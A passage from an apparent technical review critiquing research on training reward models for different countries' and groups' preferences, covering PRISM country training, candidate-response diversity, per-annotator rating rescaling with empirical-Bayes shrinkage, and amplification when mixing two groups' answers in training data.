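| Israel | 284 | 63.03 | 65.96 ± 1.12 | 67.84 ± 0.54 | 1.88 |
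| Canada | 346 | 60.40 | 63.58 ± 0.93 | 66.09 ± 0.16 | 2.51 |

The number of test pairs is inferred from the reported accuracies, which differ by multiples of one pair's share of the test set. For Mexico, that share is 0.82 percentage points.

In South Africa and Canada, the gain over ordinary training clearly exceeds the two error bars combined. In Israel, the gain of 1.88 points barely exceeds the combined error bars of 1.66. Mexico's gain of 2.46 is smaller than its combined error bars of 2.77, and Australia's gain is much smaller than its own. In Chile and New Zealand, ordinary training did slightly better.

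Even the clear gains are less certain than the error bars indicate. The bars show variation across three runs that shuffled the training pairs differently, but not the variation that comes from which people were in the test set. The gains are about 9 of 346 pairs for Canada, 7 of 281 for South Africa, 5 of 284 for Israel and 3 of 122 for Mexico. If the two Canadian models ranked one pair in ten differently, the choice of pairs alone would give the gap between them a standard error of about 1.7 points. The true figure is probably larger, because about eight Canadians supplied all the pairs.

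The tuned settings also have an unfair advantage. Oh and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and eleven values of $\beta$, and the values they list as tuned, $\tau = 0.7$ and $\beta = 1.10$, had the highest average accuracy on the test pairs. With the untuned $\tau = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, average accuracy was 62.72%, 0.6 points above ordinary training. That lead depends on Mexico, where the untuned method scored 67.65% and ordinary training scored 60.93%. The Mexico gain is the source of the claim that the method gains up to 7 points, and it amounts to about 8 pairs. Across the other six countries, the untuned method was 0.4 points worse than ordinary training.

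One control favors the method. Oh and colleagues replaced the filter with a random choice of the same number of pairs, 58% of the total, and kept the weights. Accuracy averaged 60.26%, compared with 63.73% for the filter in the same comparison. So the filter selects more useful pairs than chance does, although they had picked its threshold on these test pairs.

The claim that the method is up to 280% more data-efficient is weaker. The figure appears to be the inverse of the share of pairs the filter keeps, so it would measure how much data the method used rather than how well it used it. The highest values are for Tülu 3, where the filter kept about a third of the pairs. On that dataset, the filtered and weighted model scored 61.36%, below both ordinary training (62.86%) and no country training (62.55%).

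### Why South Africa lost accuracy

Ordinary training on South African pairs lowered the OpenAssistant model's accuracy at predicting South Africans' preferences from 64.06% to 61.80%. Splitting the test pairs by whether the general model already ranked them correctly shows how this happened. The counts below are averages over the runs, calculated from the published percentages and rounded to whole pairs.

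| Reward model | Correct among 180 pairs where annotator and general model agree | Correct among 101 pairs where they disagree | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 180 | 0 | 64.06% |
| Ordinary training | 148 | 26 | 61.80% |
| Filter without weights | 49 | 62 | 39.62% |
| Weights without filter | 164 | 18 | 64.77% |
| Tuned method | 153 | 28 | 64.17% |

Ordinary training corrected the model's choice on 26 pairs but made it wrong on 32 that it had previously judged correctly. This is probably because the South Africans in the training set and the dozen or so in the test set had different preferences, so learning from the first group made the model worse at predicting the second group's choices. The Tülu 3 model, trained on the same country's pairs, also lost accuracy there, falling from 63.35% to 61.45%, which makes it less likely that the drop was specific to the OpenAssistant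 model. The tuned method reversed most of the loss, but it finished within one pair of the model that had no country training.

Oh and colleagues call the pairs in the third column true country-specific preferences and report accuracy on them separately. High accuracy on these pairs can be a bad sign. The general model gets all of them wrong by definition, so reversing the sign of its rewards would give 100% accuracy. The reversed model would be wrong on every pair where the country and the general model agree, and its overall accuracy for South Africa would be 36%. Training on filtered pairs without weights pushes a model partway toward this reversal, because preferring the response the general model ranks lower is correct on every training pair, and the pairs that would counteract this have been removed.

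The disagreements also include mistakes and unusual preferences. Oh and colleagues list some of the most extreme responses, including an answer about cheesecake slices that ended in stray code. They caution that these subsets are a measurement tool and don't capture authentic cultural values, which would take ethnographic work to establish. A model that learned every such preference would reproduce the annotators' mistakes as well as their customs.

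Results for the larger Tülu 3 model suggest that the OpenAssistant model may have improved by learning what makes a good answer in PRISM generally, which it could have learned from any country's participants. Tülu 3 scored 62.55% before country training, slightly more than the OpenAssistant model reached after ordinary training on local pairs. Ordinary training then added 0.3 points to Tülu 3, and training with weights but no filter added 0.5. If local pairs taught a country's distinctive tastes, Tülu 3 should have gained more from them.

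A simple check would be to test the model trained on Canadians on Chilean pairs, and the model trained on Chileans on Canadian pairs. If the Chilean model predicted Chileans' choices no better than the Canadian model did, the gains would have little to do with Chile. Oh and colleagues don't report this comparison.

### From chat preferences to survey answers

Oh and colleagues tested whether country training brings a reward model closer to a country's public opinion. They used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions from international surveys with the share of respondents in each country who chose each option. They had the reward model score every option and compared the pattern of scores with the pattern of answers, using a measure on which 100 is a perfect match. After country training, the match rose from about 83 to about 92 for Chile, Mexico and Canada, but fell slightly for Australia,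 from 82.1 to 81.8.

These are large gains, but the comparison doesn't include a model with ordinary country training, and the researchers chose the four countries because the method had done best there on PRISM. The three successes are also suspiciously alike, at 92.6, 92.5 and 91.9. One possible explanation is that training made the reward model's scores for different options more similar, and flatter scores could match the spread-out answers of almost any public. Here too, it would help to know how well the Chilean model matches Mexican opinion.

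Two researchers at Stanford made that kind of comparison in a post on the forum LessWrong, *do llms learn hidden preferences from neutral feedback*. They used DPO to train four copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, each on about 600 preference pairs from American, British, Chilean or Mexican participants in PRISM. They excluded PRISM's conversations about values and controversies to test whether everyday preferences also convey a country's political opinions. Then they compared the models' answers to 2,556 survey questions with those of people in all four countries.

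No model had a reliable advantage in matching its own country's opinion, since the confidence interval for each advantage included zero. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, all four models scored about 0.74 for American and British opinion and 0.70 to 0.72 for Chilean and Mexican opinion. The British model matched American opinion slightly better than the American model did, and the Chilean model matched Chilean opinion poorly. What the base model learned before preference training apparently mattered more than whose preferences it was tuned on.

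The American and British models differed slightly in style. The researchers had both models answer 30 neutral prompts and measured 22 features of the text. The American model used slightly more colons and a more varied vocabulary, and the British model used more question marks. Only these three features differed reliably, and about one would be expected to by chance. A classifier distinguished the two models' answers with 52.67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

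The experiment is weak evidence that no transfer happens. The model was tiny, and the Chilean and Mexican pairs came from at most 65 and 67 residents. The researchers call the work preliminary and suspect that training noise explains why the British model did better than the others overall. LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text that relies on a language model. The result still suggests that 600 ordinary preferences can do little, and it doesn't contradict Oh and colleagues, who trained on conversations of every type.

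### When the candidate responses are alike

All of these experiments reweight or select choices that people made between particular responses, and a choice can only teach a model about something that differed between the options. Suppose a reward model computes its score as $\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a list of features of the response, one of which is how far it appeals to religious faith. For a pair with weight $w$, training moves the parameters in the direction

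$$w\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big[\phi(x,y^+) - \phi(x,y^-)\big].$$

If neither response mentions faith, the entry for faith in the bracket is zero however large $w$ is. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their beliefs, and others a secular one. When both candidates are secular, a religious annotator can still pick one, perhaps because it is shorter or warmer. Giving that annotator ten times the weight then teaches the model ten times as much about length or warmth. Real reward models don't separate features this cleanly, so training might shift the score of a religious reply by accident, but the data contain no evidence about whether it should rise or fall.

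To find out how similar candidate responses are, Zhang and colleagues gave the same 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, to people and to models. The polling company YouGov recruited about 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts and chose among four responses to each. One was the standard answer from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The researchers prepared the other three to represent two opposite values and a balance between them.

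Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion and custom, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values. People's choices on both dimensions centered on the balanced responses but spread widely in all directions.

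Each of the 21 language models answered every prompt 20 times, and a judge based on GPT-4o placed the answers on the same two scales. In English, nearly all the results fell in the corner for secular and self-expressive values. Only 41% of people had preferences within the range that the models covered. When one model produced four candidates for a prompt, about as many as annotators usually see, at least one expressed traditional values in 15% of cases on average and survival values in 30%. Making word choice more random didn't consistently help, because the answers then varied in wording more than in values.

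Some of the spread among people is probably noise. If the prompts were divided evenly between the two dimensions, each person's position on a dimension is based on about seven choices. Even people who picked among the three prepared responses at random would differ, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this noise can't explain why nearly every model falls in one corner, and the scarcity of traditional candidates is a finding about models that doesn't depend on the survey.

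This matters for country training because PRISM's responses came from models sampled in the ordinary way. Zhang and colleagues found that training on such responses barely changed models even when an AI judge always favored one value, and no country's preferences could be that one-sided. Similarity among the candidate responses may also explain why Tülu 3 gained so little. A Mexican participant who would have preferred a more traditional answer may rarely have been offered one.

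Zhang and colleagues propose changing the candidate responses before anyone weights the annotators. They asked one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" in a single reply, so that each response took account of the others. Traditional values then appeared in 60% of the sets and survival values in 53%. The trained models learned the judge's values much better with all four training methods the researchers used.

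Even with better candidates, country might not be a useful way to group annotators. Zhang and colleagues found that people's positions on the two dimensions differed greatly within each of the five countries but not much between them. None of the five is among the seven that Oh and colleagues studied, and the everyday prompts may have missed subjects on which countries differ. But if the pattern holds elsewhere, averaging over a country's annotators would mix traditional and secular people in similar proportions almost everywhere, and a reward model trained on Chileans would probably differ little from one trained on Canadians.

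## Rescaling each annotator's ratings

The training experiments so far weighted people by group, by output or by disagreement with a model, but not by the strength of their own preferences, although PRISM recorded it. Kirk and colleagues chose a slider over a choice between two answers partly because a slider lets people express intensity, and because researchers can turn ratings into rankings but not rankings into ratings. They also warned that slider positions are harder to compare between people than rankings are. Two people who like an answer equally may rate it 80 and 60. Researchers who use the numbers therefore often rescale each person's ratings first, which changes how much each person counts.

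### What choices leave open

The Bradley–Terry formula for a single annotator follows from an assumption about noisy judgment. In the version that *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets out, annotator $i$ has a hidden utility $u_i(x,y)$ for each response, random noise disturbs each utility, and the annotator picks the response with the higher total. If $s_i$ is the size of the noise, the chance of picking $y$ over $y'$ is

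$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{u_i(x,y) - u_i(x,y')}{s_i}\right).$$

Multiplying both $u_i$ and $s_i$ by ten leaves this probability unchanged, so an annotator who cares ten times as much and judges ten times as erratically makes the same choices with the same probabilities. The standard model sets $s_i = 1$ for everyone, and researchers cannot test that assumption from choices alone. Since choices also depend only on differences between utilities, Liu and colleagues say that researchers must impose some normalization or read the rewards only as comparisons.

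*ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on the strength of preferences, similarly notes that if people compare responses only within each subject area, the data give no basis for comparing scores between areas. The same applies to two annotators, since neither compares their own satisfaction with the other's.

This matters when a minority has strong preferences. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which 70% of users prefer option 1 by one unit of utility and 30% prefer the alternative by $M$ units. With $M = 10$, the average utility of option 1 relative to the alternative is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, so the alternative is better on average. But option 1 still gets 51% of choices (0.7 × 0.73, plus almost nothing from the minority), so a pooled reward model ranks it first. With $M = 100$, the average falls to −29.3 and the share stays at 51%.

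Aouad and colleagues show that when rewards are linear in normally distributed features, pooled training recovers a weighted average of people's preferences. A person's weight is the average variance of their choices, so people who choose predictably get less weight. The researchers conclude that the influence of the most decided people shrinks to nothing. Their formula doesn't support that for normally distributed data, because the weight falls in inverse proportion to the strength of the preference. A person's influence is the product of the two, so it levels off at a constant as the preference gets stronger. In the example, the 30% still pull the fitted gap from 1 down to 0.05.

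Their remedy, the sign estimator, replaces the logarithmic loss with one that only counts whether the model agrees with each choice. It ranks responses by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In a simulation with artificial users modeled on real ones, it cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. In the 70/30 example, where the spread is lopsided, it would also pick option 1, because most choices favor it. The average utility is meaningful only if one unit of utility means the same for everyone.

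Even less can be inferred from anonymous data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices from a mixed population don't determine which mixture of preferences produced them, and that identifying the mixture requires rankings of three or more responses. PRISM's opening turns often meet that requirement, but they don't provide a common unit for comparing annotators' ratings.

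### Three annotators, two winners

Suppose three annotators rate the same three responses on a slider. Converting each annotator's ratings to z-scores, which have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, can change which response has the highest average.

| Annotator | Raw A | Raw B | Raw C | Mean | Standard deviation | Rescaled A | Rescaled B | Rescaled C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 24.5 | −1.22 | 1.22 | 0 |
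| 2 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 8.2 | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| 3 | 65 | 50 | 50 | 55 | 7.1 | 1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Total | 145 | 180 | 140 | | | 1.41 | 0.52 | −1.93 |

B has the higher raw total because annotator 1 rates it 60 points above A, while the other two prefer A by only 10 and 15. After rescaling, A has the higher total. The change comes entirely from dividing by each annotator's standard deviation, since subtracting each annotator's mean lowers every total by the same 155 points. The division effectively weights the annotators, so one slider point from annotator 3 now counts 3.5 times as much as one from annotator 1.

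Whether A or B should win depends on why annotator 1's ratings are so spread out. Annotator 1 may use the whole slider for ordinary differences while the others don't, or may find A offensive, in which case rescaling shrinks a serious objection to the size of a mild preference. Kirk and colleagues discuss the same ambiguity with an optimist who rates two answers 75 and 70 and a pessimist who rates them 5 and 20. If the pessimist merely uses the slider differently, researchers should correct for it. But if the pessimist comes from a community that all 21 models serve badly, the correction removes evidence of that. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart from PRISM's data. For example, one model answered "Does God exist?" with "yes", and three participants rated that answer 71, 17 and 17. Either 17 could have come from a strict rater or an atheist.

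*ELQA* (2022), a dataset of questions and answers about English, uses z-scores because some raters are more generous than others, but warns that the calculation ignores which answers belong to the same question. If an annotator happened to receive mostly poor answers, their rating of a mediocre one would therefore become a high z-score. PRISM has this problem throughout, because participants wrote their own prompts and rated different answers. *ReasonEdit* (2026), which trains a reward model to judge image edits, rejects plain z-scores for ratings on a scale with a few steps. It instead converts each score to a percentile among that annotator's scores, averages the percentiles across annotators, and maps the result onto a bell curve.

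All these methods have to estimate a person's scale from that person's ratings, which contain errors. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM in which a participant gave the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, two ratings 15 to 90 points apart. The researchers searched for gaps that large, so the 44 cases don't show how common such gaps are, and Kirk and colleagues found a median gap of 1 point between repeated ratings. But an error of 50 points in one rating moves the mean of six ratings by about 8 points.

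### When rescaling changes nothing

Rescaling a person's ratings replaces each score $s$ with $as + b$. If $a$ is positive, the scores keep their order, so the preference pairs don't change, and Bradley–Terry training or DPO with the same seed produces the same model from them. The three annotators supply eight pairs, since annotator 3 tied B and C. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those pairs scores A ahead of B by 0.11 and B ahead of C by 1.32. The pairs favor A, as the rescaled ratings do, because they discard the 60-point gap that put B first before rescaling.

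*Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) describes several major open-source projects that convert graded feedback to two or three categories before the reward model averages over it. Rescaling each annotator's ratings makes no difference to the two-category versions.

Four kinds of procedure do depend on the scale:

- Summing or averaging ratings across people, as in the table. With many raters the individual quirks can cancel, which may be why rescaling barely moved the PRISM model ranking.
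- Treating small gaps as ties. With a threshold of 5 points, doubling someone's scale turns their 4-point ties into wins.
- Building a pair from two people's ratings, as Ali and colleagues apparently did. If a strict rater gives one response a 3 and a generous rater gives another a 4, correcting for strictness can reverse the pair.
- Using the size of the gap in the loss.

The last case, in which a developer multiplies each pair's loss by the gap between its two ratings, changes annotator weights the most. Before rescaling, annotator 1's gaps add up to 120 points, annotator 2's to 40 and annotator 3's to 30, so annotator 1 holds 63% of the weight. After rescaling, the shares are 35%, 35% and 30%.

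### A slope and an offset for each person

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026), a workshop paper, uses per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage to estimate each PRISM participant's scale without letting a few odd ratings distort it. The method leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts the model's scores for each person afterwards. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a dataset annotated by mental-health clinicians, instead includes a slope and an offset for each annotator in a Bradley–Terry model, partly because some experts apply stricter criteria.

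Raj first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reward model on PRISM preference pairs. It reached a pair accuracy of 64.00% on participants whose pairs it hadn't trained on. The next step relates the model's reward $\hat r$ for each response to the score $s$ that person $j$ gave it:

$$s = \alpha_j\, \hat r + \beta_j + \text{error}.$$

The slope $\alpha_j$ is the number of slider points that one unit of reward corresponds to for that person. The offset $\beta_j$ is the person's baseline, which equals their average rating because Raj centers the rewards separately for each person. This step covered 1,394 participants, all with at least six ratings.

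A regression on six ratings gives unreliable values, so PEBS moves each estimate toward the population average by an amount that depends on its reliability:

$$\alpha_j^{\text{shrunk}} = \omega_j\, \alpha_j^{\text{own}} + (1-\omega_j)\,\alpha_{\text{pop}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}.$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true slopes across people, and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of person $j$'s estimated slope. PEBS treats the offset the same way, with its own $\tau^2$. It estimates $\tau^2$ by subtracting the variance explained by sampling error from the variance of the individual estimates.

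The published variance of the true offsets is 115.7 (a standard deviation of about 11 slider points), and single ratings scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 23.5 points. With $n$ ratings, $V_j$ is about $23.5^2/n$, so the weight on a person's own average is 56% after 6 ratings, 81% after 20 and 91% after 49 (about the mean number per person in PRISM). If someone's ratings average 20 points below the norm, PEBS predicts scores 11 points below it after 6 ratings and 18 points below it after 49.

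Raj hid a fifth of each person's ratings at a time and measured how well each method predicted them after being fitted to the rest.

| Method | Typical error (slider points) | Change from the shared line |
|---|---|---|
| Reward scores without calibration | 27.13 | 6.3% worse |
| One shared slope and offset | 25.52 | |
| Each person's own slope and offset | 23.73 | 7.0% better |
| PEBS | 23.33 | 8.58% better |

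Error here is root mean square error, which weights large misses heavily. The 8.58% improvement has a 95% interval of 7.59 to 9.42%, so it is real, but it amounts to 2.2 points on a 100-point slider and leaves an error of 23 points. Most of the improvement comes from fitting each person separately, and shrinkage adds the last 0.4 points.

Most of the gain also comes from the offset. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, and adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. The offset gain appeared even when Raj scrambled the rewards so that they carried no information about the responses. PEBS predicts PRISM ratings better mainly because it learns that some people give higher scores than others. Those differences can't change anyone's preference between two responses, whereas the spread changed the winner in the three-annotator example.

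The random split somewhat overstates the method's improvement. Two ratings from the same conversation share a topic and often a model, so seeing one helps to predict the other. When Raj hid whole conversations, the improvement fell to 5.88%, while P-GenRM, a competing method that sorts users into learned types, reached 8.13%. When Raj hid each person's latest ratings, the method's improvement was 7.55%. On a second dataset, in which 100 people gave 15,000 ratings of how harmful prompts were, it was 9.66%. Raj also tried other base models on HelpSteer2, with large losses on two of them, but those tests treated five quality scores as five raters, so they are weak evidence about people.

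### Why pair accuracy stays the same

PEBS left pair accuracy at 0.6834, exactly where the shared line had it. Raj proves that this must happen whenever every shrunk slope is positive, by the argument for preference pairs above. The calibrated score for person $j$ rises whenever the reward rises, so the ranking of that person's responses is fixed. One of the 1,394 participants had a slightly negative slope, which reverses the ranking, but that wasn't enough to change the accuracy to four decimal places. (The figure is higher than 64.00% because Raj measured it on a different set of pairs.)

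Any benefit therefore has to come from the sizes of the rewards. The Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7% on average, but the median change was near zero, and Raj attributes the gain to a minority of people with unusual offsets. That explanation is doubtful, because the offset cancels in a comparison between two responses that the same person rated:

$$(\alpha_j \hat r_1 + \beta_j) - (\alpha_j \hat r_2 + \beta_j) = \alpha_j(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2).$$

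If each pair came from one person, the gain must come from the slopes.

Raj also argues that calibration should help when developers next train the language model on the rewards, for instance with the reinforcement-learning algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO). In a test on PRISM, PPO training with uncorrected rewards collapsed once the model had drifted a certain distance from its starting point, while training with PEBS rewards remained stable. But for any one person, a slope and an offset change only the balance between the reward and the penalty for drifting. In the closed-form solution, halving the reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty $\beta$. A lower slope could therefore have stabilized training as a stronger penalty would, even if differences between people did not contribute. Giving the comparison run one shared slope of the same average size would show whether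 the individual slopes mattered.

The argument applies less to DPO, which has no reward model, although Raj lists it alongside PPO as a method that consumes reward scores.

### What demographics predict

If women rated more generously than men, or older people used more of the slider, researchers could correct for scale by group. Raj tested for such differences by age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency, using an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in slopes and offsets into a part between groups and a part within them. After correction for the number of tests, only the effect of gender on the offset was significant, and it explained 1.8% of the variance.

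The offsets have a standard deviation of 11 points, so 1.8% of their variance corresponds to a gap of roughly 3 points between the average man and the average woman. Two participants picked at random differ by about 12 points. Gender is therefore a weak predictor of how someone uses the slider, and age and region are weaker still.

Weighting by age or gender therefore can't replace rescaling. A developer who matches the annotators to the census still has generous and strict raters in every group, and needs ratings from each person to tell them apart. Raj found no large differences in slope between groups for the attributes tested. With large differences, a training method that uses the size of the gaps between ratings would give some groups much more influence than their weights were meant to give them.

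The result doesn't show that groups want the same answers. A slope and an offset describe how a person's scores relate to one pooled reward, and two people with identical values can still choose opposite answers to a question about abortion. The slope also isn't a pure measure of scale use. In a regression it equals

$$\alpha_j = \rho_j \times \frac{\text{spread of person } j\text{'s ratings}}{\text{spread of the rewards}},$$

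where $\rho_j$ is the correlation between the person's ratings and the pooled reward. Someone who uses the whole slider but disagrees with the pooled reward gets a low slope, just like someone who agrees with it and barely moves the slider. Raj acknowledges part of this, estimating that real differences between people's values account for much more of the variation in slopes than noise does.

The list of attributes also leaves out ethnicity and religion, although Li and colleagues found that public reward models fit ethnic groups unequally in all nine cases they audited. Political orientation isn't among the demographic questions that Kirk and colleagues list for the PRISM survey, so it is unclear what the test of that attribute measured.

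### Retraining on relabeled pairs

The largest numbers in the PEBS paper come from training new language models. Raj used the corrected rewards to relabel PRISM's preference pairs, trained models on the new labels with DPO, and tested them on pairs from the 20% of participants left out of the training data. Pair accuracy rose by 12.90 points for Mistral-7B (averaged over seven seeds) and 8.81 points for Llama-3-8B (one seed).

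All seven Mistral runs gained, with a 95% interval of 11.97 to 13.82 points. That implies a standard deviation of about 1 point between seeds, so training noise can't explain the gain. But the paper doesn't name the comparison arm, so it's unclear what the gain means.

Rescaling alone can't have changed the labels, except those of the one participant with a negative slope, because the corrected and uncorrected rewards pick the same winner in any pair that one person rated. Relabeling, however, replaces the participant's own choice with the reward model's prediction. The model's pair accuracy is 0.6834, so it disagrees with participants on about 32% of pairs, and relabeling would reverse those labels even without calibration.

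The source of the gain then depends on what the retrained models were compared with:

- If it was the original model before any preference training, the gain measures what DPO on PRISM does, and ordinary human labels might have achieved much of it.
- If it was a model trained on the participants' own choices, the gain comes from replacing human labels with those of a reward model. These are more consistent, and a model may learn more from them.
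- If it was a model trained on labels from the uncorrected reward, the two sets of labels should be almost identical. A 12.90-point gain would then need another cause, such as dropping pairs with small corrected gaps or pairing responses that different people rated.

The reward model scored 64% on new participants. If the retrained Mistral model did about as well as the reward model that labeled its data, the comparison arm scored about 51%, which is barely better than chance and which an untrained model could easily score. The 51% estimate is a guess, and it assumes that both tests used similar pairs.

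The reward model had also trained on choices from 80% of the participants. If Raj held out a different 20% for the DPO test, some test participants' preferences had already leaked into the labels.

Whichever comparison it was, relabeling works against the purpose of PEBS. The method exists because one pooled reward fits no individual annotator, yet relabeling replaces a participant's choices with the pooled reward's wherever the two disagreed, so the dissenting choices are lost from the data. Higher accuracy on strangers' choices is unsurprising, since the pooled reward predicts a stranger's choices better than one person's quirks do.

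### Who shrinkage hurts

Compared with using the shared slope and offset for everyone, PEBS reduced the prediction error for 1,002 of the 1,394 participants and increased it for 392, or 28.1%. The shared line is complete shrinkage, so those 392 were hurt by moving away from the average, probably because a few unrepresentative ratings distorted their personal estimates. Raj instead attributes the increases to shrinkage, which is optimal on average but wrong for the rare person who really is extreme.

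Comparing PEBS with each person's own unshrunk fit better shows who loses from shrinkage. PEBS predicted better for 77.3% of participants, so the unshrunk fit would have been better for about 316 people. Some of these results are due to chance, but others probably come from people with unusual scales who gave too few ratings to establish that. For example, if someone's true average is 30 points below the norm and they gave 6 ratings, PEBS would on average place them 17 points below it. Their scores would then look 13 points harsher than predicted, as if every response had been worse than usual.

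People who supply fewer ratings therefore have less influence on their own fitted scales, much as they have less influence under unweighted pooling. Raj notes that if such people come disproportionately from underrepresented populations, shrinkage will pull those populations toward the majority's scale, and recommends auditing minority raters wherever extreme opinions matter for policy. With about 3 ratings per person, PEBS predicted worse than the shared line, and it was reliably better only with 5 or more. Fitting each person separately took 20 ratings per person to match the shared line.

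## Mixing two groups' preferences in measured proportions

Training on one group's ratings at a time moves all the weight at once, so it can't show what happens when a developer moves only part of it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, filled in the steps between. They trained models on corpora in which one group supplied 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the answers, then measured which group each model agreed with. (This team is separate from Liu, Shi and Sun, who wrote the survey for statisticians.)

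### Answers from opinion polls

The preferences come from OpinionQA, a collection of 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center asked a panel of about 10,000 Americans between 2017 and 2021. Liu and colleagues compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who have at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They used each group's most common answer to represent it, and kept only questions on which the two groups' answers fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. That left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

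They split each set into two halves, covered and uncovered questions. For each covered question, they trained the models on 25 rewordings written with help from GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, so the party corpus has 2,500 examples. The models never saw the uncovered questions in any form.

PRISM's participants rated chatbots' answers, whereas Pew's respondents gave their own opinions and weren't asked how a chatbot should reply. A Democrat who wants stricter gun laws might still prefer a chatbot that sets out both sides. The corpus also omits disagreement within each group. If 55% of Democrats choose one option and 45% another, it contains only the first. In the weighted loss, each group therefore has a single preference, and the corpus share $p$ is the weight on one group's preference.

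The selection of questions makes large effects more likely. The 200 party questions are 13% of the collection, and the groups disagree on each of them by construction. The two answers also differ in substance, unlike many of PRISM's candidate responses.

### The agreement score

Let $n_1$ be the number of questions on which a model gives group 1's answer and $n_2$ the number on which it gives group 2's. The agreement score is

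$$\text{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}.$$

A model that gives the Democratic answer to 72 party questions and the Republican answer to 28 scores 0.72. A score of 0.5 means no lean. The score leaves out answers that match neither group. These made up less than 3% of answers to covered questions in almost every setting, but 8 to 19% of answers to uncovered questions.

The reference line is $\text{Agr}(p) = p$, where a corpus with 60% Democratic answers produces a model that sides with Democrats 60% of the time. Liu and colleagues call it amplification when $\text{Agr}(p)$ is further from one half than $p$ is, on the same side. Averaged over the eight uneven mixes from 10% to 90%, amplification can be at most 25 points, which happens when the model always sides with the larger group.

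### Five training procedures

The three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, had learned only to predict text. Every procedure began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce the answers in the corpus. Some then used DPO on pairs in which one group's answer is preferred to the other's, and some used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In this version of GRPO, the model answers a question eight times, the program picks one group's answer as the target with probability $p$ and the other's with probability $1-p$, and training makes answers that match the target more likely.

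Only the last stage used the mix under test, and earlier stages used an even split. The table shows amplification in points, as an unweighted average of the published scores for three models and three pairs of groups.

| Training stages | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
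| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On covered questions, the models favored the larger group more strongly than its share of the training data would predict in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, pair of groups and training procedure. Llama scored 0.72 after SFT on a corpus with 60% Democratic answers and 0.26 after SFT on one with 40%. It scored 0.97 after DPO on data with a 70% share for college graduates. The procedures that ended in GRPO stayed closest to proportional.

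On questions the training data did not cover, the models still leaned toward the group with more of the corpus, so training on one set of questions changed answers to others. But in 43 of 45 combinations, they leaned less than in proportion to the group's share. Most of the change came as that share moved between 30% and 70%. A developer who changes a group's weight should therefore expect a strong response on the questions in the training data and a weaker one elsewhere.

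Adding up to five times as many general-knowledge examples to the corpus reduced amplification only slightly, and amplification also appeared when training started from chat-tuned models. It mostly disappeared when Liu and colleagues trained the models to write out their reasoning before answering, and agreement then stayed close to the reference line.

### What the top answer hides

The agreement score exaggerates amplification because it counts only the model's most probable answer. A model that learned a 60% Democratic corpus perfectly and gave the Democratic answer a probability of 0.6 on every question would score 1, because that answer would always be the most probable.

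Chance reduces this effect a little. If the researchers assigned the two groups' answers to the rewordings at random, the Democratic answer would have a majority among a question's 25 rewordings about 85% of the time at a 60% share and 98% of the time at 70%. A model that copied each question's proportions exactly would therefore score 0.85 and 0.98, and its average amplification would be about 21 points. SFT's average was 15, so by this score it amplified the corpus less than exact copying would have.

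Liu and colleagues anticipated the objection and repeated the analysis with a score that uses the full distribution of answers. Amplification shrank, most of all for SFT, but stayed positive, and they conclude that scoring only the top answer isn't the cause. Their second score has a similar flaw. It measures how much closer the model is to one group's respondents than to the other's, then divides by the distance between the groups, which they note is small on many questions. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose an option, a model that chooses it with probability 0.6 is 0.05 from the Democrats and 0.15 from the Republicans. The difference of 0.1 equals the distance between the groups, so a probability of 0.6 is enough for the maximum score of 1. A cleaner check would compare the probability the model gives to each group's answer with $p$.

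The models were trained to reply with an option's number. In another test, the researchers reversed the order of the options but kept the numbers running upward. The trend usually reversed too, so models trained on more Democratic answers gave fewer of them. The models had apparently learned to favor certain numbers more than certain opinions. Free-form chat has no option numbers, so these curves may not carry over to preference training on it.

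### How large a change in share exceeds the noise

Liu and colleagues repeated the party experiment with three seeds for all three models and five procedures. The seeds changed the order of the examples, the starting values of the added parameters and the random draws in GRPO, but not the examples themselves. The standard deviation of the agreement score, pooled over the eleven mixes, ranged from 0.012 to 0.076. Both extremes came from OLMo, the lowest after SFT and DPO and the highest after SFT, GRPO and DPO.

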